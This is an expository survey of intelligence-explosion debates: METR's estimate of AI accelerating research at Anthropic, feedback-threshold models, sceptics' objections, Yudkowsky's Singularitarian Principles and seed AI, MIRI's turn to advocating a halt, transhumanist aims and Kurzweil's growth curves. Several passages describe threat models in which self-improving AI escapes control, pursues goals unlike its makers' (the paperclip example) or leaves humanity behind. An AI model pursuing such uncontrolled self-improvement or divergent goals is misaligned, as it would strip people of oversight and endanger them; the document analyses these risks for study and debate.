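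METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025. Its researchers guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. If that is right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied it by about 1.7. This is more than the 1.35 calculated above from the share of work that AI leads. If both figures are accurate, AI must also be making people much faster at the work they still lead. AI would also have to multiply research labour by more than 1.7, because progress usually rises less than in proportion to labour.

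Outsiders cannot check the estimate, though. METR relied on AECI, Anthropic's internal measure of AI capability, instead of the public Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, which co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, which critics say weakens it as a check on the company.

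The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. A company can train its largest models on the usual schedule while giving its researchers many more computers for testing ideas, which would speed up research even if AI did none of it. To separate the two effects, METR would need to know how much of the computing went to experiments and how much AI improved each experiment.

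OpenAI has since proposed a measure of progress that other companies could also publish. According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, the company released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, and a base model has been through only the first stage of training. The measure would make that stage easier to compare across companies but would miss improvements from later stages, including reinforcement learning.

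### Whether the loop sustains itself

Even feedback too weak to sustain itself can speed up research, so a doubling of research speed does not amount to an intelligence explosion. To simplify Cunningham and colleagues' reasoning, suppose each point on the Epoch index makes the next one 15% harder to achieve (their threshold) and better AI offsets 9 of those 15 percentage points (their rough estimate of the current feedback). If the staff, money and computing power for research keep growing at a steady rate, that growth has to offset only the remaining 6 points. Progress then settles at 15 ÷ 6, or 2.5, times the pace it would have without feedback.

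| Productivity gain from AI per index point | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 9% | 2.5 |
| 12% | 5 |
| 14% | 15 |
| 15% or more | keeps rising |

A doubled pace is therefore about what feedback below the threshold would produce, so METR's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. But feedback can have large effects even if it doesn't sustain itself. At 12%, society would have to cope with five years of progress every year. A small error in the estimate also matters much more near the threshold than far below it.

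Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Their argument that AI could cross it requires returns to research above 1, and they cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if returns stayed that high and no bottleneck slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

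This calculation shows how quickly progress could speed up, but it is not a realistic timetable. In the simple power law, if capability becomes infinite after *n* years, the percentage growth rate after *t* years is *n*/(*n* − *t*) times its starting value. If the growth rate increases tenfold in 1.5 years, *n* is about 1.67, so something would have to stop the process within the next two months, before capability became infinite.

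These estimates also rest on the large assumption that no bottleneck gets in the way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the source of the estimates, reports that a large share for computing power would cut the returns roughly threefold, to about 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on computing power is mixed.

They also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had only a tenth as many researchers, so a huge increase in researchers could plausibly speed it up. But the effects of adding and removing labour need not be symmetrical. In the earlier two-input model with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold cut in labour reduces research effort to 18% of its former level, but no increase in labour can more than double it. The thought experiment therefore shows that researchers matter at present,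 but not how much a million more would add.

Training time is another constraint. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, which sets a lower limit on what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. Companies could get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

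### The sceptics' case

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), the information systems researcher Mohamed El Louadi argued that Good's paper still had no empirical support after sixty years. He found no system that had kept improving itself without human direction. He wrote that experiments designed to produce such self-improvement made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had invented every major new design of 2023 to 2025.

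The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence against Good's prediction than they seem. He predicted what would happen once machines could design better machines than people can, and for nearly all of that time machines could not. As late as January 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of the approved code at Anthropic. Both Good's supporters and his critics would therefore have expected no explosion by then.

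El Louadi's two main graphs add little. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of acceleration, but he calculated it from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law, which relates computing power to a model's errors. The line would therefore be smooth even if AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other graph compares rising investment with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. A rise from 90% to 93.6% removes 36% of the errors, more than the 29% removed by a rise from 44% to 60%.

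He also expected each improvement to take less effort if AI were automating its own development. But an explosion can happen even if the effort per improvement rises, as long as the supply of AI labour grows faster.

If METR's estimate is right, El Louadi's claim that progress has not accelerated is out of date. His observation that people still direct the process has held up better. At Anthropic, people led roughly three-quarters of the research in August 2026 and supervised the rest.

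The writer and investor Ramez Naam made a more up-to-date case in September 2026. According to Noahpinion's summary, he argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that diminishing returns should make each improvement in AI produce a smaller speed-up, and that continued acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress had sped up. METR's report contradicts this last point, at least for one company and on that company's own index, but it does not refute the others. OpenAI's figures on human intervention support the first point, and Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is roughly what one would expect from diminishing returns.

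The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but point out that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule one out, for the reason just given against El Louadi.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that current systems could sustain a self-improvement loop at all. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that some programs already improve parts of their own machinery. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software of its own coding agent and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some that its developers use to train its underlying language model. But people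 set the objectives for all these systems, and Klainerman does not see how optimising for a given objective could lead to a new conceptual framework. He asks what objective a machine would have had to optimise to discover calculus or evolution.

This objection is stronger against a lasting explosion than against the start of one. The growth models depend on AI becoming more efficient, which ordinary engineering has often achieved without a scientific revolution. But if today's methods have a limit that only a new concept can raise, progress would stall there unless AI or people could supply that concept. Klainerman also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". Fifteen months later, OpenAI's chief scientist co-signed a paper stating that AI had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion.

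*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. Better data may not settle the question, because people who disagree about it also make different assumptions about how AI research works and may interpret the same new figures differently. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Those figures would at least improve estimates of the returns to research.

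### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast that AI would be superhuman at AI research in 2027. The group also put the chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" by the end of that year at 35–65%. Such an AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a slightly lower standard than superintelligence. In less than two years, the group had moved its forecasts several years away from 2027 and then back.

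Others warned of even shorter timelines. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more and better evidence. The magazine considers forecasts of a few months outliers even within AI safety circles, where most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Many of these forecasters know one another and rely on the same few measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

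Tadepalli does not expect superintelligence in 2027. His main objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but a superhuman AI researcher may not quickly lead to an AI that matches experts in every other field. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in biology, for example, may be slower, noisier or more expensive than in AI research. An AI researcher might design excellent learning algorithms and still have to wait for the data those algorithms need. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from one stage to the next as more AI research, so that faster AI research automatically brings the later stage closer, an assumption that evidence from inside Anthropic cannot test.

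The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, expects AI to progress at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Patel thinks AI research has a similar supply of easy discoveries for anyone persistent enough to look. The comparison leaves out the compute bottleneck. A mathematician can often test an idea by reasoning alone, but an AI researcher has to train models.

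The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz falls between these forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed development down. He thinks forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting, and that some are now overreacting to a few points on Anthropic's graph. He also warns that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change when a milestone arrives. In the simplified model above, raising the feedback from 12% to 14% per index point triples the eventual pace, and no published measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two values.

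## Singularitarianism: from forecast to programme of action

"Singularitarian" at first meant anyone who expected superintelligence to arrive. Since 2000, it has mainly meant someone who also acts on that forecast, for example by changing careers to work on superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in the 2030s but carries on as before fits only the original meaning.

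Mark Potts coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes the concept of a Singularity. He wrote as Mark Plus and belonged to the Extropians, an early transhumanist movement. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a singularitarian as someone who considers it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and works to do so. The definition it replaced described singularitarians as advocates of the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky wanted them to advocate the event itself, which excluded people who merely expected it. Kurzweil later returned to something closer to the original meaning in *The Singularity Is Near*, where a singularitarian is someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

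### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky was 20 when he published the first version on 1 January 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he published a companion text, "The Plan to Singularity", on the same day. Four of his nine principles define a singularitarian, and the other five describe what most singularitarians believed.

Under the principle of Activism, Yudkowsky counted helping when an opportunity arises as 25% commitment, looking for opportunities as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%. Under Ultratechnology, the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about by technical means. Someone who expects it to trigger Armageddon can still be a singularitarian, as long as they keep that belief out of the engineering. Globalism excludes anyone who wants a private Singularity, such as someone who hopes to become the first upload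 and leave everyone else behind. Singularitarians must share whatever fate they expect for humanity and treat another group's success as their own.

In the remaining definitional principle, called simply Singularity, Yudkowsky made the more doubtful claim that people's beliefs about the Singularity should make little difference to what they do, whether they expect rapid economic growth or a planet converted into computers. That makes sense only if nothing people do beforehand affects which kind of Singularity they get, and most of his later work assumes the opposite.

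The descriptive principles contain the reasons for acting. The principle of Apotheosis is the hope of endless life and growth for every human being, which Yudkowsky contrasted with a world in which 150,000 people die every day. Under Solidarity, he argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He expected that someone would eventually build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would leave later generations with the same choice, while people already alive died of old age. He even thought humanity might share the goal of building a superintelligence certain to exterminate humans, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

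Under the principle of Nonsuppression, singularitarians do not try to stop other people's research. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short global war, yet he opposed banning or regulating it. He expected a ban in the industrial democracies to leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. He also expected that supporters of different technologies would waste their efforts sabotaging one another, and that a law against nanotechnology would soon be extended to AI.

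### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's original plan was to build a seed AI, a first system designed to understand and improve its own workings. It could start out less intelligent than its makers, who would only need to make it capable of taking over the work of improving itself. They would not need to design a superintelligence themselves.

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky said that each improvement to such a system has to make it intelligent enough to find a larger one, or the process fizzles out. This threshold is much the same as in the strong form of Good's claim.

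In *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, part of his debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky considered who might pass that threshold. Programmers who only partly understood intelligence might create a mind that was less intelligent than they were but much faster, and it might improve itself to superintelligence. He called this the major nightmare scenario, because nobody would have controlled the machine's goals. Programmers with deep insight might instead create a mind that changed itself with provable precision. He saw no other way to build a "Friendly AI", his term for one that reliably acts for people's good. In a third scenario, programmers might bring a system to average human ability even though it could not improve itself, perhaps by using huge amounts of hardware. He thought this less likely and admitted that it would count somewhat against his view.

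If a single project's AI could reach superintelligence by itself, the first project to succeed would decide the outcome for everyone, and a few people with the right ideas might succeed before a large company did. So far, AI has developed more along the path Yudkowsky thought less likely, with companies using enormous data centres to improve it step by step while people still lead most of the research. One of these companies may still produce something like a seed AI, but a small charity is now very unlikely to do so.

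### The practical argument

The argument for devoting one's efforts to superintelligence runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence is coming.
2. Its effects will be immense.
3. Those effects depend on how people build the first system.
4. Therefore, working on it outweighs other causes.

Superintelligence does not have to be certain to deserve attention. Chalmers made his remark about a 1% chance and a hundred people in reply to Drew McDermott, who thought environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important topic, and Daniel Dennett, who thought the same of people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if another is more important. A hundred people thinking about the Singularity would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. This is a good argument against dropping the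 subject, but it does not show that superintelligence is more important than other causes.

The effects would almost certainly be immense if growth continued far beyond the human level. But they could include human extinction or the end of ageing, so their size alone is not enough to decide whether to speed superintelligence up or slow it down.

The claim that the outcome depends on how people build the first system is more controversial. In 2000 Yudkowsky himself largely denied it. He expected forces so powerful that ideological differences between people "wouldn't raise a blip", and he thought greater intelligence would bring better ethics. If he was right, the builders could influence when superintelligence arrived but not whether it was good.

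By the time he spoke to Horgan, Yudkowsky had changed his mind. His example was an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Preferring a world full of paperclips is not an error of reasoning, so making the AI more intelligent would not make it kinder. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his work might still prove unnecessary if there is no intelligence explosion, if methods for controlling weaker AI also work on superintelligence, or if advanced AI turns out to be moral after all. In that case, his institute's money would have been better spent on mosquito nets against malaria. He thought such an outcome improbable but gave no figures. The possibility that existing control methods will carry over is particularly hard to rule out, since nobody has a superintelligence to test them on.

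To conclude that this work outweighs other causes, one also has to assume that it makes enough difference to the outcome. Many people object that tiny probabilities of vast stakes can justify anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^20 future lives has an expected value of 100 billion lives, about twelve times the present world population. By this reasoning, the cause with the largest imagined future would always take priority. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007.

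A 1% chance of a Singularity is not tiny, but a particular group may have only a tiny chance of improving the outcome. Suppose there is a 1% risk that superintelligence will kill everyone, and that a hundred researchers can together remove a hundredth of that risk. Counting only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, they would save 820,000 lives on average, or 8,200 per researcher. If they removed only a millionth of the risk, they would save 82 lives, fewer than one per researcher. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Defenders can still reach their conclusion by counting trillions of future people, but the objection is to that kind of reasoning.

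The researchers could also make things worse. Yudkowsky's institute spent its first years trying to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, which it now expects to kill everyone. The argument therefore gives a good reason to study superintelligence, but putting it above all other causes requires believing both that the danger is substantial and that there is a workable way to reduce it.

### Hurry, build it safely, delay or stop

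People who accept that superintelligence is coming and will matter enormously still disagree about what to do. The case for hurrying is that people are dying now. At 150,000 deaths a day, if superintelligence ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would mean about 550 million more deaths, or about 7% of the world's population. Even on this generous assumption, and counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than seven percentage points.

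Others want to build superintelligence, but safely. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, takes this view in *Looking into the Future*, an extract in Greater Kashmir from a book by James Barrat. He says people should try to develop AGI with far more caution than they would need for Ebola or plutonium. This policy works only if a careful project can finish before a careless one. Yudkowsky thought the need for precision would slow the careful project down, so it would need a head start or much better ideas.

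Those who favour delay want more time to solve these problems. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed in July 2026 to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than one year. An open letter described in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. No company or country can easily slow down alone, because its competitors could overtake it. An agreement to slow down together would need a way for each party to check that the others were complying.

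The Future of Life Institute, a US charity, went further in a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The main practical difference between delaying and stopping may be that a delay follows a rough schedule, whereas the ban would end only when its conditions were met.

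### How the Singularity Institute changed course

The Singularity Institute has at different times wanted to build superintelligence quickly, to build it safely and to stop its development. Yudkowsky founded the institute with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) acknowledged that it originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because it assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality.

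Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption while working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a problem he called Friendly AI and which is now known as alignment. MIRI dates its change of focus to about 2003, but Yudkowsky had doubts earlier. In the April 2001 revision of the Principles, he still thought a superintelligence would probably be highly ethical, but he no longer knew whether this would mean kindness and love.

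The institute still hoped to build superintelligence itself. In a talk posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky reasoned that someone had to build a Friendly AI, and that it had to be the institute. From about 2006 to 2012, the institute focused on building communities of people interested in such risks, and its Singularity Summits became a meeting place for future founders of AI companies. It turned to theoretical research in 2013 and to more practical engineering in 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the engineering effort had "largely failed".

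MIRI turned to politics in 2023, partly because its leaders had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of them more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI. The public and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than the institute had expected. At a US Senate forum on AI, majority leader Chuck Schumer began by asking participants how likely a doomsday scenario was. MIRI now put policy and public communication ahead of research and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the halt would have to last "a very long time", until the world found a realistic way forward.

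Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with this choice. She thought the institute was better at research, and that technical evidence would persuade government advisers better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One reader of the update objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure would be weak evidence of how hard the problem is. This objection weakens MIRI's case for pessimism but not necessarily its case for a halt, since new researchers with new ideas would also need time.

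To support a halt, Yudkowsky had to give up Nonsuppression. Around 2016 he still told Horgan that he did not see how any law could delay AI for very long on a planet where computers were everywhere. A halt looks more feasible now, because the most advanced AI requires so much specialised hardware. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares, now MIRI's president, said that training such a system takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. He wants the United States and China to track these chips as they would fissile material, and he thinks an agreement between the two would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone. But if AI training becomes much more efficient, developers may need so few chips that governments would struggle to find them.

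In November 2025, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available. The institute has also compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China is willing to cooperate. In mid-2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

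MIRI (2026) wrote in May that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 50%, and gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as about 10%. Neither probability is tiny, but MIRI's chance of securing a treaty may be small. In 2024 MIRI considered its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, and chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

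In the same update, MIRI still wrote that it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance through uploading, and let those people work out how to align AI. Under the Principles of 2000, someone who supports only a particular kind of Singularity can still be a singularitarian, so this position arguably fits Yudkowsky's old definition. But he told Horgan that he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because people had given it too many incompatible meanings.

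### David Wood's Singularity Principles

The British futurist David Wood uses a similar name for very different principles. Yudkowsky's principles describe a group of activists, whereas Wood's are recommendations for society as a whole. Di Berardo (2022), in *The Singularity Principles*, announced Wood's book as a guide to anticipating and managing extremely disruptive technologies. According to Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, the recommendations apply to nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technology, as well as to AGI and superintelligence. Wood explains in Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* that they cover which features a technology should have, how to develop it responsibly and how to make sure people follow the recommendations.

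In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, Wood argues that society should adopt the principles immediately because AGI could arrive as early as 2030, though he finds arrival some time before 2050 more credible. He doubts that anyone can predict the date confidently, because research on one of the human abilities AI still lacks might fail, succeed, or unexpectedly provide several at once. Even if AGI is decades away, he thinks society should start now, because he expects adoption to take a long time, as action on climate change has.

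Wood also thinks the principles would help people manage other powerful technologies, so his programme could be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrived, and he does not need to justify it by a small probability of an immense outcome. But a small group could not carry it out alone, because governments and companies around the world would have to adopt it. MIRI's proposed halt has the same difficulty.

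## What transhumanists want from superintelligence

Transhumanists want people to live longer, become more capable and decide for themselves what happens to their bodies and minds. Many hope superintelligence will bring this about, but their aims are older than Good's argument, and people could pursue most of them without superintelligence.

### From Huxley to the Extropians

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, gave the movement its name in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*. He compared humanity to someone "suddenly appointed managing director of the biggest business of all", evolution, and unable to refuse the job. He thought most people developed only a small fraction of their abilities, and he wanted the whole species to transcend itself, with "man remaining man". He proposed to achieve this through education, better health, more beautiful towns and techniques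 for reaching spiritual experience, and he did not mention thinking machines. He also called for "quality of people", and critics of transhumanism later cited his support for eugenics.

Modern transhumanism began with Max More, a philosopher who moved from Britain to California. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its present sense. He and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and *The Extropian Creed* reports that the first issue had 50 copies. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its mailing list introduced many people to transhumanist ideas. The Extropians' principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that More later replaced with "open society".

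Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to attract people of all political views and make transhumanism academically respectable. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Its members wanted different things. Pearce mainly wanted to abolish suffering, in other animals as well as humans, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering.

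In his essay *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argued that human biology limits people to a small part of the possible ways of living, thinking and feeling. He saw the opportunity to explore the rest as the core transhumanist value. He wrote that this requires global security, technological progress and wide access to the results. Security matters for superintelligence because a technology that killed everyone would end the exploration.

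### A cure for ageing

The simplest use for a superintelligence is medical research. If ageing is a biological process that people could in principle repair, a machine better than any biologist should find out how sooner than people would. Kurzweil expects AI to find treatments, and he expects nanobots, robots small enough to work inside the body, to repair tissue. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), a critical review of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), quotes a heading according to which "diligent people" will reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030.

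Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year to a person's remaining life expectancy every year. Someone expected to live another 30 years would live another 60 if medicine added half a year each year, another 300 if it added nine-tenths of a year, and indefinitely if it added a full year. Medical progress well short of escape velocity could therefore still greatly lengthen life, as long as it continued.

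Sarosiek objects that ageing involves complex interactions between genes, environment and the body's regulatory systems, as well as molecular damage. This complexity is a reason to doubt Kurzweil's date, but a superintelligence should be good at dealing with it. Testing is the harder problem, because a trial that shows people living to 120 takes decades, however intelligent its designers are. Researchers could instead measure biological markers that predict lifespan, but they would first have to establish that the markers still predicted lifespan in people whose ageing they had altered.

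Sarosiek also thinks that life gets its meaning from being finite, so an immortal being would have no reason to care what happened to it. But a cure for ageing would not make anyone immortal. The Marquis de Condorcet, whom Bostrom quotes, speculated in the eighteenth century that death might one day come only from extraordinary accidents or a very gradual wearing out. People could still die, and those who did not want to live longer could decline further treatment. Her objection is stronger against a mind that could restore itself from a backup after any accident.

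### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil does not want superintelligence to remain a separate tool. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected nanorobots throughout people's bodies and brains, and described the result as "an intimate merger" of human and machine. He fits this into a history of the universe in six epochs, each with its own way of storing information:

1. Physics and chemistry store it in the structure of atoms.
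2. Life stores it in DNA.
3. Brains store it in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology stores it in hardware and software.
5. Human intelligence merges with its technology.
6. Intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the universe.

Kurzweil's fifth epoch begins with the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects nanobots to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to artificial neurons in the cloud during the 2030s. A person could then draw extra thinking capacity from the cloud, much as a phone uses a distant data centre. Because the artificial part could keep growing while the brain stayed the same size, most of a person's thinking would eventually happen outside the brain.

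*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a dialogue, shows why the merger matters so much to Kurzweil. When More spoke of "the remaining human future", Kurzweil objected that the phrase made people think they were about to lose something. He prefers "post biological" to "post human" as a term for what follows the Singularity, because the new intelligence would derive from human designs and the study of human brains, and would still hold the better human values.

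That inheritance is far from guaranteed. As Yudkowsky's paperclip example showed, a machine can be highly intelligent without sharing its makers' values, and people who built one by studying brains might copy our ability to learn but not our kindness. The merger also has to happen in time, and an AI in a data centre doesn't have to wait for surgeons and regulators to approve a brain implant. In one version of the Singularity, which More described and associated with Moravec, AIs free of human "legacy hardware" leave people behind unless the AIs choose to raise them to their level. If the merger did happen, whoever ran the cloud would have access to people's thoughts. Sarosiek fears that companies or governments could use such links to monitor or even rewrite what people experience.

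### How Kurzweil builds his curves

Kurzweil's confidence that all this will happen by the middle of the century comes from the law of accelerating returns. In the dialogue with More, he derives it from two assumptions. The computing power that a dollar buys, *V*, is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers, *W*, and computers add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

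*V* = *aW*

d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Together these give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil adds that spending on computers, *N*, also grows exponentially, so that d*W*/d*t* = *bNV*. The percentage growth rate of *V* then rises exponentially, which makes the curve a double exponential, as he describes. However, the solution he printed is a slower curve, in which the logarithm of computing power rises with the square of time.

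He fitted such a curve to twentieth-century calculating machines and computers. On this curve, $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^*c* − 11) calculations per second, where *c* is the number of centuries since 1900.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | about 10^16 | 11 months |
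| 2049 | about 10^26 | 8 months |

To estimate when computers would match human brains, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for one brain and 2 × 10^26 for ten billion brains. On his curve, $1,000 buys enough computing for one brain around 2023 and for ten billion around 2049. He doesn't worry much about errors in the brain estimate because the curve is so steep. If the brain needed a hundred times as much computing, the first date would be only about six years later.

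Kurzweil's equations come very close to producing an infinity. In emails with Moravec, he noticed that if spending grew in proportion to knowledge, instead of at a fixed exponential rate, his model would become the version of Moravec's model that reaches infinity. He found this outcome hard to imagine and assumed that the formulas "stop just short" of it. He also thought that someone, though perhaps only a superintelligence, would be able to understand events at every stage. His Singularity is therefore much less of a barrier to knowledge than Vinge's.

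### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's evidence goes beyond the computing curve. To show that change has been accelerating since life began, he plotted when major events happened, from the first cells to the personal computer, against the time until the next event. On logarithmic scales, the points fall roughly on a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present.

Critics reply that the choice of milestones can produce this line by itself. Because people remember more about recent times, someone might list events from 1 billion, 100 million, 10 million and 1 million years ago, and so on. Each gap would then be 90% of the time left before the present, and the points would form a perfect line whatever the events were. A scholar in 1500 with the same bias would have drawn an equally straight line, with the gaps shrinking to nothing around 1500. Kurzweil answered by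 plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern in all of them. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit his theory, but all fifteen compilers may have shared the bias towards recent events.

Even if the line is genuine, it also supports less than Kurzweil needs. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress". The figure follows from his assumption that the pace of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the pace it reaches by its end, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460, years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. If each decade counts at its starting pace, the total is half that. Neither total can be checked, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress.

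The other main criticism is that exponential growth ends. Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled lists of milestones himself, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the standard equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

The second term is tiny until *A* gets close to the ceiling, *K*. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, then even after a ten-thousandfold rise, growth is only 1% slower than a pure exponential would be. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how near the ceiling is from a long record of rapid growth. The "knee" at which Kurzweil expects an exponential to take off doesn't help either, because its position depends only on the scale of the graph.

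Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when the old one flattens. Computing has moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the overall trend continued each time. He expected integrated circuits to slow by about 2020 and another technology, probably carbon nanotubes, to succeed them. The end of Moore's law therefore need not end progress in computing, but four past successions do not guarantee a fifth on schedule. The fifth is already late, since the leading AI systems still run on silicon chips. The $700 graphics card of 2020 mentioned earlier also offered less than a twentieth of the computing per dollar that his 2002 curve gives for that year.

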